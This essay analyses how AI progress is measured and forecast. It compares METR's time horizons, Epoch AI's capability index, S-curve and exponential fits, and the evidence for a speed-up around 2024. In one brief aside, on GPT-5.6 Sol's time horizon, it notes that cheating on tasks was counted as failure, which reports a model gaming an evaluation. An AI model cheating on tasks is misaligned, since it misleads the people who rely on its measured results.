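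The statistical methods behind AI indices don't remove this problem. The ECI assumes that a model's score on a benchmark follows a logistic curve in the difference between the model's capability and the benchmark's difficulty. With a steepness of 1, going from a score of 27% to 50% takes one unit of capability, and going from 50% to 88% takes two. These distances depend on the choice of a logistic curve, and other curves that could fit the scores about as well would stretch some parts of the scale and compress others.

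The time horizon looks more promising, because hours have a true zero and two hours are twice as long as one. Lewis replies that this makes hours a good measure of time, but not necessarily of capability. He compares Claude Opus 4.5, which has a 50% horizon of 293 minutes, with Claude Opus 4.6, which has one of 719 minutes. If capability were proportional to the horizon, this one update would have been a bigger advance than all previous AI progress combined.

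He also suggests that the growth may be exponential because the time a person needs for a task rises exponentially with the task's difficulty relative to the person's ability. For instance, an adult may take slightly longer than a mathematician on simple arithmetic, but weeks longer on a question from a doctoral exam. If so, an AI model that improved by equal steps of difficulty would have an exponentially growing time horizon, and the exponential would come from how long people take. The data fit this idea but don't prove it. On METR's tasks, each doubling of the horizon corresponds to a gain of about six percentage points in the total score, so steady growth in the score looks like exponential growth in hours.

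Rescaling never changes which of two models is better, but it can turn an acceleration into a slowdown, as taking logarithms did for the series 1, 4, 9, 16, 25. It can also change the size of an acceleration. Suppose a horizon grows from 1 hour to 2 in the first year, to 4 in the second and to 16 in the third. Progress in the third year is then twice as fast as in the second if measured in doublings, and six times as fast if measured in hours.

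METR's side replies that human time is a meaningful reference point even if it doesn't measure capability itself. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* found that the time experts need strongly predicts whether a model will succeed, so the scale isn't arbitrary in the way an index is. *Interpreting the METR Time Horizons Post* adds that human time has the practical advantage of putting results from different tests on one scale, from GPT-2 to systems that write complex programs. Kwa describes the horizon as a way to turn benchmark results into an intuitive comparison with people. He stands by the estimated rate of improvement on software and research tasks, but warns that a doubling of the horizon doesn't double the amount of work AI can automate.

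METR's estimates of how long tasks take humans depend on whom it hires. A top engineer would finish many of the tasks faster than METR's contractors did. If the engineer were three times as fast on every task, every horizon would shrink by a factor of three and the doubling time would stay the same. The choice of people changes the doubling time only if their speed advantage varies with task length.

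Lewis's example of Claude Opus 4.6 counts against equating hours with capability, but METR doesn't equate them when it fits its trend. On a logarithmic scale, the step from Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 is 1.3 doublings, compared with at least 12 between GPT-2 and Claude Opus 4.5. The example also depends on a time horizon that drops to 7 hours 11 minutes on private tasks. With that figure, the update adds only about half as many hours as all the progress before it.

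His broader point still holds, and it applies equally to people who think AI progress is slowing. A flattening benchmark score is no better a measure of capability than a rapidly rising time horizon.

Some forecasts don't need a unit of capability. The date when an AI model first completes half of a fixed set of month-long tasks is the same whether we plot hours, logarithms or scores. But the scale matters when a forecaster extends a straight line to predict that date. If a time horizon has grown from 1 hour to 2 and then to 4 in successive years, a straight line through the last two points reaches 167 hours (one working month) in a little over five more years on a logarithmic scale, and in more than 80 on an ordinary scale.

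## Can the data tell exponential growth from growth about to flatten?

A forecaster who extends a straight line on a logarithmic scale assumes that growth will stay exponential. Modis argues that natural growth never stays exponential, because its rate is proportional both to the growth already accomplished and to the growth that remains. Such growth follows a logistic curve. A rumour, for example, spreads slowly at first because few people know it, fastest when half the population knows it, and slowly again when hardly anyone is left to tell. Early on, the number of people left to tell barely changes, so the curve is almost exponential.

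### How far an S-curve gets before it looks like one

Let $p$ be the share of its ceiling that a logistic curve has reached. An exponential with the same early growth is then $1/(1-p)$ times as high as the logistic. The table shows how slowly the two curves separate. Its last column assumes an early doubling time of 131 days, METR's figure for models since 2023.

| Share of ceiling reached | Exponential is higher by | Distance from the inflection point |
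|---|---|---|
| 10% | 11% | 415 days before |
| 13% | 15% | 359 days before |
| 25% | 33% | 208 days before |
| 50% | 100% | 0 |
| 75% | 300% | 208 days after |

The first four gaps come from Modis's table. He thinks most readers will agree that nobody could confuse the two curves once they are 15% apart, when the ceiling is still more than seven times the current level. That may be true of a quantity that people can count. But the top of METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.5 is more than twice the estimate, so even the gap at the inflection point, where the exponential is twice as high as the logistic, would fit inside the uncertainty about a single model.

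Analysts also fit their exponential to all the data, including the part that has begun to bend, which hides the bend for longer. Modis found that an exponential described cumulative US oil production about as well as a logistic from 1859 to 1951, when the cumulative total had reached around 20% of the ceiling.

In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), the current version of METR's original study, Kwa, West and colleagues prefer an exponential because it has only two parameters and fits with an $R^2$ of at least 0.96. An $R^2$ this high is weak evidence that the growth rate is constant. If the growth rate rose steadily to twice its initial value over the window, a straight line through the logarithms of evenly spaced, noise-free data would still have an $R^2$ of 0.993. The result is the same if the growth rate fell steadily to half its initial value. Kwa and colleagues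 say that without signs of levelling off, it is "essentially impossible to predict" when or whether a plateau will come.

### Modis's record with ceilings

Accepting that growth must end doesn't tell us where the ceiling is. Modis fitted an S-curve to world population from 1900 to 2009 and found that growth had clearly departed from an exponential by the 1980s. When he fitted one to population since the time of Christ, in 50-year steps, the 20th-century slowdown was invisible and population was only 23% of the way to its ceiling. A simulation study he cites put the uncertainty about that ceiling at up to 75% in either direction. For Moore's law, he required the curve to level off by the late 2020s instead of estimating the end of growth from the data.

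One of his early forecasts did very well. Using data up to 1988, he predicted that AIDS would level off at 2.3% of all US deaths, while other forecasts ranged from pessimistic to catastrophic. AIDS deaths followed his curve closely through the mid-1990s and then fell.

His forecasts for the internet were too low. In 2005 he concluded that internet use had already reached its ceiling in the US, at 72% of the population, and would not rise much above 67% in the EU. Today more than 90% of people in both places use the internet. He expected use in the rest of the world to grow from 18% to 33% in ten years, and it is now well over half.

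Modis did expect a new S-curve after about a decade of slow growth, especially in Africa, China and India, where much of the infrastructure was missing. This makes the forecast more reasonable but harder to test, because any growth past the ceiling can count as the start of the next curve. He also suggested that the US and European ceilings differed because of different ways of life. This explanation made a temporary pause look like a permanent limit.

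### An inflection point in June 2025

*Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026) applies the S-curve argument to METR's time horizons for 15 record-setting models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, released in November 2025. The best-fitting logistic curve has its inflection point on 6 June 2025. If that is right, the time horizon's growth in minutes per year had already peaked eight months before the paper came out, whereas METR sees steady exponential growth in the same data.

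The two fits differ mainly in how they count errors. Let $h_i$ be METR's estimate of model $i$'s horizon and $\hat h_i$ the height of the curve on the model's release date. Ge and colleagues minimised the squared error in minutes, while METR minimises it in logarithms:

$$\sum_i (h_i - \hat h_i)^2 \qquad \text{against} \qquad \sum_i (\ln h_i - \ln \hat h_i)^2$$

Suppose a curve is 30% too high for both a model with a 4-minute horizon and one with a 160-minute horizon, roughly that of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. The errors are 1.2 and 48 minutes, and their squares are 1.44 and 2,304. The second squared error is therefore 1,600 times the first when measured in minutes, but the two are equal when measured in logarithms.

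A fit in minutes therefore depends almost entirely on the last few models. GPT-2 has a horizon of 2 seconds. A curve that put it at 5 minutes would be 150 times too high, but the error would add less than 2 to the mean squared error across the 15 models. Ge and colleagues describe progress since September 2024 as a steep linear climb, which is what the middle of an S-curve looks like.

Fitting a curve to the logarithms of the data gives every AI model equal weight. The growth rate of a single logistic curve, or S-curve, can only fall, but METR's series has grown faster since 2024 than over the whole period. The best-fitting logistic therefore has a ceiling so high that the curve is effectively an exponential.

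Fitting the logarithm of the horizon suits these data better than fitting the horizon in minutes, because METR's errors grow with the horizon. The interval for GPT-4 is about 5 minutes wide and the one for Claude Opus 4.5 is more than 9 hours wide, yet a fit in minutes gives far more weight to models like Claude Opus 4.5. The drawback of logarithms is that a 2-second result from 2019 affects the curve as much as any recent result. Someone who objects to this could drop the early models and keep the logarithms.

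Ge and colleagues report how well five curves match METR's horizons. Three of the curves split capability into a base model and the ability to reason. The last column gives the root mean squared error.

| Curve | What the fit optimised | Mean squared error | Typical error (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single logistic | errors in minutes | 27 | 5 |
| Two-part, logistic | probability of the task results | 204 | 14 |
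| METR's exponential | errors in logarithms | 340 | 18 |
| Two-part, flexible splines | probability of the task results | 512 | 23 |
| Two-part, exponential | probability of the task results | 2,875 | 54 |

The single logistic has the best score by a wide margin, but it is the only curve in the table fitted to minimise the quantity the table reports. Ge and colleagues call the comparison with METR's exponential unfair, because the fits minimise different quantities, and "not rigorous", because their own models have more parameters. They also tested every curve on the data used to fit it.

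The bottom row shows how much the fitting method matters. The two-part exponential becomes a plain exponential if reasoning adds nothing, so it can match anything METR's curve can. Its score is still more than eight times worse. The curve's shape can't explain that difference, so it must come from what each fit was optimised for.

### What later models did to the forecast

GPT-5 came out two months after the inflection date of 6 June, with a horizon of 137 minutes on METR's old tasks. The curve was still rising then, so if it passes close to GPT-5, its value at the inflection was below 137 minutes. Its ceiling is twice that value, so it would be below 274 minutes, or 4 hours 34 minutes.

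Claude Opus 4.5 scored 4 hours 49 minutes on the same tasks. Anthropic released the model five days after the last one in the fit and ten weeks before the preprint. This score alone doesn't refute the ceiling, because its confidence interval extends down to 1 hour 49 minutes. A sceptic could also point to the model's 80% horizon of 27 minutes, which was no better than that of older models, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*.

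Later results come from METR's revised tasks, so the ceiling must first be converted to that scale. METR (2026) puts GPT-5 at 214 minutes on those tasks, which makes the ceiling lower than 7 hours 8 minutes. METR's main estimates for Claude Opus 4.6 (about 12 hours), GPT-5.6 Sol (11.3 hours if cheating counts as failure) and an early version of Claude Mythos Preview (at least 16 hours) all exceed that limit. These estimates are uncertain, and some of Barry's corrections bring Claude Opus 4.6 down to about the limit or below it. But the limit is generously high, and the single logistic curve was very probably wrong about the ceiling.

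Critics reached this verdict before the evidence supported it. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, wrote that OpenAI and Anthropic debunked the preprint "in real time" by releasing new models on the same day. But nobody can place a model on METR's chart until METR has tested it.

The blogger Scott Alexander attacked the fit on better grounds in May, after METR had measured a newer model well above the curve. His Astral Codex Ten post *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* puts the fit at the top of a list of S-curves called too early. The list includes official forecasts that yearly solar installations would level off, which were wrong year after year, and UN projections that falling birth rates would stabilise, which they repeatedly failed to do. Alexander, who also co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, picked only failures, leaving out successes like Modis's forecast for AIDS. The list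 therefore shows that people often call a plateau too soon, but it can't show what share of such calls are wrong.

Ge and colleagues later turned the preprint into a position paper for the machine-learning conference ICML. They changed the title from a question to a claim, *Position: AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially*, but repeat in the abstract that they don't aim to establish a rigorous forecast of their own. Their more modest point, that forecasts of exponential growth are fragile, doesn't depend on the June date.

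### Two S-curves multiplied together

The two-part model makes a different forecast, which the failure of the single curve leaves standing. Ge and colleagues suggest that base models improved quickly until the cost of scaling them became prohibitive, and that reasoning then kept overall progress going. They write the horizon as

$$h = \gamma_1\, b(d)\,\bigl(1 + \gamma_2\, r(d)\bigr)$$

where $d$ is the release date, $b$ is base capability, $r$ is reasoning capability (zero for models without it), and $\gamma_1$ and $\gamma_2$ are constants. In the version with the smallest error, $b$ and $r$ are both logistic. The base curve has its inflection point on 21 November 2024 and the reasoning curve on 6 June 2026, a year to the day after the single curve's.

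Multiplying makes sense if reasoning amplifies whatever the base model can do. Ge and colleagues also prove that a product of evenly spaced S-curves grows for a long time before it flattens. Their theorem covers

$$f(x) = \prod_{i=1}^{k} \sigma(x - i\alpha), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

with $\alpha$ of at least 2. The growth rate of $f$ is roughly the number of components that have not yet levelled off. It starts at $k$ and falls by one each time a component saturates, so even the long period of growth is a gradual slowdown. METR's series has instead sped up. The fitted model can accommodate this, because it lets reasoning arrive late and climb at its own pace, but the theorem doesn't explain it.

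The results for Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview don't show whether the two-part model is right, because both were released before its forecast moves away from METR's exponential, around 3 July 2026. Their horizons do seem to be longer than both curves predicted. If the horizon had doubled every 207 days from GPT-5 onwards, the rate in METR's paper, it would have been about six and a half hours when Claude Opus 4.6 came out, but the measured horizon was 12 hours. This suggests that both forecasts were too low, but it doesn't favour either shape.

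Evidence from after July suggests that progress has not plateaued. METR's October assessment estimated that progress at Anthropic was about twice as fast as before, and press coverage of METR's November chart described continuing gains on tasks that a program can check. But a logistic curve keeps rising after its inflection point, so a few months of gains could also fit a curve that passed its inflection point in June. The two-part model looks less likely than it did in February, but later data haven't refuted it.

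Ge and colleagues say that their forecast depends on whether another breakthrough as large as reasoning is coming, which no one can tell from a curve. Modis describes growth through successive breakthroughs more generally, as a cascade of small S-curves inside a larger one that eventually flattens too. Airspeed records, an example from Astral Codex Ten, rose through several generations of engine before they stopped rising.

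Alexander recommends Lindy's law to someone who knows nothing about when the next breakthrough will come. This rule of thumb says that a process will last about as long again as it has lasted already. If a trend is $a$ years old, one version of the rule gives it a probability of $a/(a+t)$ of surviving another $t$ years. He dates the current era of AI to 2019, which made it seven years old, with a 22% chance of ending within two years. This result also depends on the starting date. Counted from the first reasoning models in September 2024, the trend was only 20 months old and had a 55% chance of ending within two years.

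### Fits that speed up

Measurement error can produce an acceleration as easily as a plateau. Imagine three horizons of 40, 80 and 160 minutes, measured at equal intervals. They lie on a perfect exponential. A logistic curve satisfies

$$\frac{1}{y} = \frac{1}{K} + c\,\rho^{t}$$

where $K$ is the ceiling and $c$ and $\rho$ are constants, so three points determine it exactly. If the last measurement comes out 20% too low, at 128 minutes, the curve has a ceiling of 200 minutes and has already passed its inflection point. If it comes out 20% too high, at 192 minutes, $1/K$ is negative, and the curve shoots up to infinity 1.3 intervals after the last measurement. An error far smaller than METR's usual margin separates a plateau from a singularity.

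Superexponential growth plays a large part in the forecasts behind *AI 2027*, which Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025. In one version, each doubling of the time horizon takes 10% less time than the one before. This could happen because very long tasks may need few skills that somewhat shorter tasks don't already require, so going from one month to two could be easier than going from one day to two. Some data also support superexponential growth. Kwa and colleagues found that o3 lay above the long-run trend ($p = 0.006$). Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* puts the doubling time in 2025 at roughly 3.5 months, followed by a big jump in the time horizon in early 2026, though that jump rests on an unreliable measurement.

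A trend that has sped up may not keep speeding up, however, because its growth rate may have risen once and then stayed constant. Kwa and colleagues report that a hyperbola, the simplest curve that reaches infinity at a finite date, fits their data poorly. A double exponential fits at least as well as an exponential, because it includes the exponential as a special case, but with data on only 12 frontier AI models, they thought the extra parameters would mostly fit noise.

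The assumption of a 10% saving also does most of the work in the forecast. If the next doubling takes $D$ months, all future doublings together take

$$D\,(1 + 0.9 + 0.9^2 + \dots) = 10D$$

months. With $D$ at 4 months, the horizon becomes infinite in 40 months, whatever it is today. A horizon of 8 hours would reach a working month in about 15 months, and a horizon of 1 minute would get there in 30. Being wrong about current ability by a factor of 480 would therefore change the forecast by only 15 months, compared with almost three years under exponential growth with the same $D$. It is odd for a forecast based on measured horizons to depend so little on the measurements.

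The successor to that forecast, the AI Futures Model of December 2025, has an adjustable setting for how much easier or harder each doubling of the horizon gets. When one user set it so that the horizon grew exponentially with effective training compute, the forecast arrival of an automated coder was not until 2042.

### Four curves through the same results

*(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* (Moss, 2026) is the clearest test of whether METR's data can tell these shapes apart. Moss fitted the task results, the difficulty of the tasks and the trend in ability in a single Bayesian model, instead of taking METR's horizons as given. Ability in this model is a linear function of the logarithm of the horizon, so a straight-line trend in ability means the horizon grows exponentially. Moss compared the straight line with a quadratic, a power law that can bend either way,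 and an S-curve with a ceiling.

All four fitted about equally well. On a standard score for predicting results left out of the fit, they differed by at most about 6 points, and their probability forecasts for individual tasks were almost equally accurate. But their forecasts for the 50% horizon differed greatly, as the table shows with 95% intervals in brackets. Moss associates the 125-year threshold with an automated coder in the AI Futures forecasts.

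| Trend in ability | Horizon reaches one month | Horizon reaches 125 years |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | September 2028 (March 2028 – May 2029) | July 2032 (June 2031 – October 2033) |
| Quadratic | November 2027 (March 2027 – October 2028) | December 2029 (July 2028 – March 2032) |
| Power law | January 2028 (May 2027 – January 2029) | June 2030 (December 2028 – January 2033) |
| S-curve | almost never | almost never |

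Among the power laws, the data favoured growth faster than exponential, but the S-curve, which implies a slowdown, fitted just as well. Whether growth appeared to be speeding up or slowing down therefore depended on the family of curves chosen. Moss also tried a curve with a singularity at an unknown date. The estimated date hardly moved from the initial assumption, so the data contained no information about when the singularity would occur.

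Equal scores don't prove that the shapes are equally plausible. Moss's model lets each AI system lie above or below the trend, so a system's other results can predict a missing result whichever trend is right. Predicting the results of systems released later, as Epoch AI does in its comparison of eight curves, is a harder test. Moss's main analysis also used only METR's revised results, which leave out the earliest systems. Thomas Kwa replied that with data back to 2019 he would expect a straight line or a slightly accelerating power law to fit best. Moss then added the older systems and found even smaller differences between the four curves, although all of them fit poorly around a visible kink in the series.

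The intervals in the table are too narrow, as Moss says, because the model treats the time humans need for each task as exactly known. METR's data also contain much less information than the number of attempts suggests, because an AI system's repeated attempts at the same task tend to have the same result. Nguyen and Fithian found that 83% of these sets of attempts were all successes or all failures, while a model that assumes independent attempts predicts about 60%.

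Moss's other main claim, that METR overstates 80% horizons about tenfold, has weaker support. A statistician who works with METR built a similar model and got 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's. This dispute is about the level of the trend, but the trend's shape determines how much the level affects forecasts. An 80% success rate can mean an 80% chance of completing a task of average difficulty for its length or, more strictly, a task of that length picked at random. Switching to the stricter definition delays the forecast date for a one-month horizon by 20 months on the straight line and by 11 months on the quadratic.

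More results like the current ones won't separate the curves much further, because the curves differ most at time horizons of months and years, far beyond the longest of METR's tasks.

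## Did AI capabilities speed up in 2024?

The four curves that Moss compared differ mainly at time horizons that nobody has measured yet. A change of pace in 2024 should be easier to establish, because models were released both before and after it. Epoch AI's analysis of models up to December 2025 found that the best ECI score rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 points a year afterwards. A later version puts the rates at 6 points a year for non-reasoning models and 14 points a year for frontier models since September 2024. The pace roughly doubles in both versions. The date and the earlier rate differ because the first analysis searches for a breakpoint, while the second sorts the models by type.

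### Searching for a breakpoint

For the first analysis, Epoch AI extended the ECI back to December 2021 and kept the 17 record-setting models out of 149. It fitted them with a line that can bend once:

$$y(t) = a + b\,t + c\,\max(0,\; t-\tau)$$

Here $y$ is the record score, $\tau$ is the breakpoint, $b$ is the slope before it and $b + c$ the slope after it. Epoch AI tried 5,000 dates for $\tau$ and kept the one with the smallest squared error, 8 April 2024. The slope is 8.3 points a year before that date and 15.5 after it, or 1.85 times as steep. By refitting the line to resampled data, Epoch AI also calculated 90% intervals:

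| Estimate | 90% interval |
|---|---|
| Earlier rate (points a year) | 6 to 11 |
| Later rate (points a year) | 13 to 18 |
| Ratio of the two | 1.3 to 3.1 |
| Breakpoint | March 2023 to August 2024 |

A line with a bend always fits at least as well as a straight one, so Epoch AI compared the two on AIC and BIC, scores that include a penalty for each extra parameter. Lower scores are better. The bent line scored better on both AIC (43.6 against 48.8) and BIC (47.0 against 50.4). But these scores count the breakpoint as one parameter, which understates how easily a search through 5,000 dates can find a bend in noise. If the breakpoint counted as three parameters, the bent line would still score slightly better on AIC (47.6 against 48.8), but the straight line would score better on BIC (50.4 against 52.7).

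The earlier rate is less certain than the later one. Only six of the 17 records came before the breakpoint, and three of those appeared within eight weeks around the start of 2022. Epoch AI also warns that ECI estimates from before 2023 are highly uncertain. The record barely moved for a year after GPT-4, as Claude 3 Opus scored only 0.8 points higher in February 2024. By late May, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro had helped raise it another 5.8 points. This jump after a flat year explains why the search finds a bend in the spring. However, the flat year could partly reflect an error in GPT-4's score, which has an interval 18 points wide. The June 2023 version of GPT-4 scored 4 points lower than the original.

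Epoch AI ran the same kind of search on METR's time horizons and found that growth became 40% faster in October 2024. That speedup is smaller than the ECI's but within the interval for the ECI's ratio. The two searches also compare recent progress with different earlier periods, because METR's series goes back to GPT-2 in 2019.

### Splitting the models by type

In its later version, Epoch AI drew two lines using scores as of 1 September 2026. One runs through 10 non-reasoning models, from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5, and the other through 13 reasoning models, from o1-mini in September 2024 to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. Each model set a record for its type, so GPT-4.5 is included even though it scored 5 points below o1, a reasoning model released two months earlier.

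In this analysis, Epoch AI fixed the date of the change at the arrival of the first reasoning models instead of estimating it as before. The rate before the change is lower mainly because the line starts with GPT-4, which leaves out the steep rise of 2022 and early 2023. Epoch AI had to choose this starting point because the first model in any data set automatically counts as a record. Here that model would have been LLaMA-65B, which Meta released 18 days before GPT-4 and which scored 16 points lower.

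The April and September dates conflict less than they seem to, because a breakpoint in April 2024 is roughly what we would expect from a jump in September. When o1-mini came out on 12 September, the reasoning line was already 4.7 points above the non-reasoning line. A trend line that can bend but not jump has to steepen before the jump to reach the higher level. If we extend the reasoning line backwards, it meets the non-reasoning line at the beginning of February 2024.

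But non-reasoning models also sped up in 2024, so reasoning models don't fully explain the acceleration. The non-reasoning record rose by 0.3 points in the almost one year from GPT-4 to Claude 3 Opus, then by 11.1 points in the next year, from Claude 3 Opus to GPT-4.5. The later rate of 14 points a year is much faster than the average of 6 over those two years, but only about 1.3 times as fast as the second year alone.

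### Four measures and eight curves

Progress could also have sped up gradually, without a breakpoint. In its April 2026 study, Epoch AI tested this on the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, a mathematics index and WeirdML V2.

Epoch AI built the mathematics index from results on individual questions in several benchmarks, including MATH Level 5, FrontierMath and a mock version of the AIME, a US school competition. The chance that model $i$ answers question $j$ correctly is

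$$p_{ij} = \sigma\bigl(a_j(\theta_i - b_j)\bigr)$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, $\theta_i$ is the model's ability, $b_j$ is the question's difficulty and $a_j$ is how sharply the question separates stronger models from weaker ones. The WeirdML index works in a similar way, after an adjustment for scores that a model could get by guessing and for questions on which a perfect score is impossible.

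Epoch AI prepared each data set under its four rules for selecting cases, two of which produce a daily series. It then fitted eight curves, with $t$ in years since the first observation:

| Curve | Formula | Pace of progress |
|---|---|---|
| Single line | $a + bt$ | constant |
| Split by type | one line for each type of model | can jump and change slope |
| Piecewise line | a line with at most one breakpoint | can change once |
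| Log-augmented line | $a + t(b + c\ln t)$ | rises ever more slowly |
| Quadratic | $a + bt + ct^2$ | rises by equal steps |
| Power law | $a + b(t+t_0)^p$ | rises |
| Exponential | $a + be^{ct}$ | rises by a constant percentage |
| Hyperbola | $a + b/(t_0 - t)$ | becomes infinite at $t_0$ |

Only the split and the piecewise line could have shown a slowdown. Epoch AI restricted the last five so that three could show only a speed-up and two could show either a speed-up or steady progress.

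To choose between the curves, Epoch AI used expanding-window validation. For the ECI, it fitted each curve to data up to June 2024 and measured how far the predictions were from the actual scores over the next six months. It then added one observation, fitted the curves again and repeated the process through the rest of the data. It chose the curve with the lowest average error. For releases, Epoch AI averaged the errors both by model and by day, so that months with many releases would not dominate the result.

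Epoch AI then checked whether the winner depended on a few data points. It removed one observation at a time, or a tenth of the data at a time for daily series, and compared the curves again. It counted a curve among the best if that curve beat the original winner in at least 5% of these trials. In a series of 20 or fewer models, one such trial is enough. Epoch AI describes the check as approximate, not as a formal statistical test.

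Fitting separate lines to reasoning and non-reasoning models gave the best predictions on the three measures that sped up (the ECI, the time horizon and the mathematics index). The fitted lines show a jump in performance, then a trend roughly two to three times as steep for reasoning models. Several curves that steepen gradually also predicted well, so Epoch AI says it can't determine a precise growth rate. Separate lines can also represent a jump with no change in slope, but Epoch AI didn't fit a version that required the slopes to be equal. Its validation therefore doesn't directly compare a faster rate with a one-off gain.

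For WeirdML V2, the single line was best, but Epoch AI cautions that the test has little statistical power to detect a break because the record from before the reasoning models is short. The validation also did not test whether the trend models could predict the arrival of reasoning models, since its first fit already used data up to January 2025, four months after the first ones came out. The WeirdML result is therefore only weak evidence that there was no break.

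### The method behind the ECI

The ECI uses a method from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025). The paper fits 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks without using the models' release dates, so the method does not force capability to rise steadily. Its search for a breakpoint in the record capability scores since 2023 found one in April 2024. The slope was 0.352 units a year (about 8.4 ECI points) before the breakpoint and 0.689 units a year (about 16.4 ECI points) after it.

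Ho and colleagues left models from before 2023 out of their main analysis because few of them had enough benchmark results. In an appendix, they included these models to check whether leaving them out had affected the result. With them included, progress over the whole period averaged 0.42 units a year instead of 0.55, but it still sped up by a factor of about 1.7 in mid-2024.

| Analysis | First models | Earlier rate (ECI points a year) | Later rate | Ratio | Date of change |
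|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, breakpoint search | December 2021 | 8.3 | 15.5 | 1.85 | April 2024 |
| Ho and colleagues, main analysis | 2023 | 8.4 | 16.4 | 1.95 | April 2024 |
| Ho and colleagues, with older models | 2019 | – | – | about 1.7 | mid-2024 |
| Epoch AI, split by type | March 2023 | 6.4 | 14.2 | 2.2 | September 2024 (fixed) |
| Epoch AI, METR's time horizon | 2019 | – | – | 1.4 | October 2024 |

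All five estimates point the same way, but they are not five independent findings, because four of them use largely the same benchmark scores.

Ho and colleagues also tested how often their search raises a false alarm. They simulated AI models and benchmarks, gave each model scores on a random quarter of the benchmarks, and searched the results for accelerations. When the simulated pace of progress doubled, the search usually detected the change within two or three months. When the pace stayed constant, the search still detected an acceleration 38% of the time on average, and between 14% and 54% depending on the noise and the length of the record. With this false alarm rate, even a search that never missed a real acceleration would multiply the odds that progress had sped up by only $1/0.38$, or about 2.6, when it raised an alarm. The historical ratio of 1.95 also fell just short of the factor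 of 2 required for an alarm. A breakpoint search alone therefore can't establish that progress sped up in 2024.

### A faster rate or a single jump?

The scores since 2024 provide better evidence. If reasoning models had brought only a single jump, their line would have stayed 4.7 points above the non-reasoning line. By June 2026, it was 18.2 points above the extrapolated non-reasoning line. The initial jump accounts for about a quarter of this gap, and the steeper slope for the rest.

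The result holds without the first reasoning models. From o1 in December 2024, after most of the jump, the record rose by 19.8 points in just under 18 months, or 13.4 points a year, which is still about twice the non-reasoning rate. The evidence therefore favours a faster rate that has lasted at least until mid-2026 over a single jump, though the size of the speed-up depends on which earlier period we compare it with.

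Epoch AI is cautious about what caused the speed-up, because developers made several changes within a few months. Models used more computation to answer each question, began to write out their reasoning before answering, and were trained with more reinforcement learning. "Reasoning model" is a convenient label for all three changes. If developers had already begun to use more reinforcement learning in early 2024, that could also explain why non-reasoning models started improving faster before o1 came out. Release dates alone can't separate the effects of these changes.

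### Gains in mathematics and programming

The speed-up may be real but limited to certain kinds of work. Epoch AI points out that the three measures that sped up concentrate on programming and mathematics, which developers have tried to improve. A program can check most answers in these fields, so they are well suited to reinforcement learning. Progress may not have sped up as much on tasks that are harder to check.

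WeirdML complicates this explanation. It also consists of programming tasks that a program can score, yet it is the only measure without a detectable speed-up. Epoch AI suggests this is because developers have not aimed their recent training at tasks of this sort. If so, whether progress speeds up depends on how closely a task resembles the ones developers train on, not simply on whether it involves code. But the WeirdML record is too short to give any theory strong support.

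A direct test would need a measure that covers other kinds of work and goes back well before 2024. The ECI covers a wider range of benchmarks than the other three measures, but Ho and colleagues say their collection is probably biased towards mathematics and reasoning. Mertens and colleagues collected workers' ratings across many occupations, but their comparison starts in the second quarter of 2024, so it can't show whether progress was slower before then.

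Some evidence suggests that high scores don't carry over fully to ordinary work. In November 2026, Epoch AI researchers tested six models on real tasks from their own jobs, according to *Our latest work*. None of the models met the standard the researchers expect of an employee, including the two with the highest ECI scores. The test doesn't show how fast models are improving at such tasks, because a model can fall short of the standard and still be much closer to it than its predecessors were.

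### Could the ECI and the time horizon share an error?

The time horizon is the best check on the ECI, because METR uses its own tasks and its own way of scoring them. Ho and colleagues found that their capability scores predict the logarithm of the time horizon well, with an $R^2$ of 0.85. The mathematics index is a much weaker check because it partly repeats the same results. FrontierMath, MATH Level 5 and the mock AIME are all among the 38 benchmarks that Ho and colleagues used.

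However, a close match between the ECI and the time horizon doesn't prove that both measure general capability, because they could also match if both depend on the same narrow set of skills or share a measurement error. An equal error in every score leaves the slope unchanged, so a shared error could make a lasting speed-up appear only if it began around 2024 and kept growing.

Two possible artefacts fit this description. One is that newer models often use more computation on each question. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that benchmark scores depend on how much computation a model uses, and their capability score is not adjusted for speed or price. If developers keep increasing the computation used per answer, both measures could rise faster even if progress at a fixed cost did not speed up. The higher scores would still be real, but they would partly reflect greater spending.

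The other possibility is that developers increasingly train for the kinds of tasks that appear in benchmarks. Ho and colleagues looked for this by dividing benchmarks created since 2024 into those on which major developers had published results and those on which they had not. Models scored 0.12 units higher on the first group, which is about two months of progress at the later rate. Similar differences often appeared when they divided the benchmarks at random.

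The extra progress between April 2024 and the release of GPT-5 is about 0.45 units. Even if the whole 0.12 were an artefact that had arisen since April 2024, it would explain only about a quarter of the speed-up, so training for particular benchmarks is unlikely to have produced all of it. A broader version of the problem remains possible, because training on mathematics and code in general could raise scores on both groups.

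### The scores since 2025

The most recent ECI scores don't suggest that progress is still speeding up. GPT-5, released in August 2025, divides the reasoning models' record into two periods of similar length. In Epoch AI's data, the record rose by 13.4 points from o1-mini to GPT-5, or 14.8 points a year, and by 12.5 points from GPT-5 to Claude Fable 5, or 14.9 points a year.

The near-perfect match is partly luck, since the interval for Claude Fable 5 alone is consistent with anything from 11 to 19 points a year in the second period. But the data show no sign of the continuing acceleration that exponential or hyperbolic growth in ECI points would produce. On this index, AI progress seems to have changed pace around 2024 and then held steady. Because the ECI behaves roughly like a logarithm of the time horizon, steady progress on it still corresponds to exponential growth in the time horizon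 measured in hours.

There is also no clear evidence of a slowdown. Claude Fable 5, released on 9 June 2026, scored 162.5, and no later model in the data, which runs to mid-August, beat it. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 161.1 and Claude Opus 5 scored 161.6. By 13 August, the trend line had reached 164.5, so the record was about seven weeks behind it. But the record was still within Epoch AI's 90% prediction interval of 161.2 to 169.9, and an earlier record had gone unbeaten for longer, from o1 in December 2024 to Gemini 2.5 Pro at the end of March 2025.

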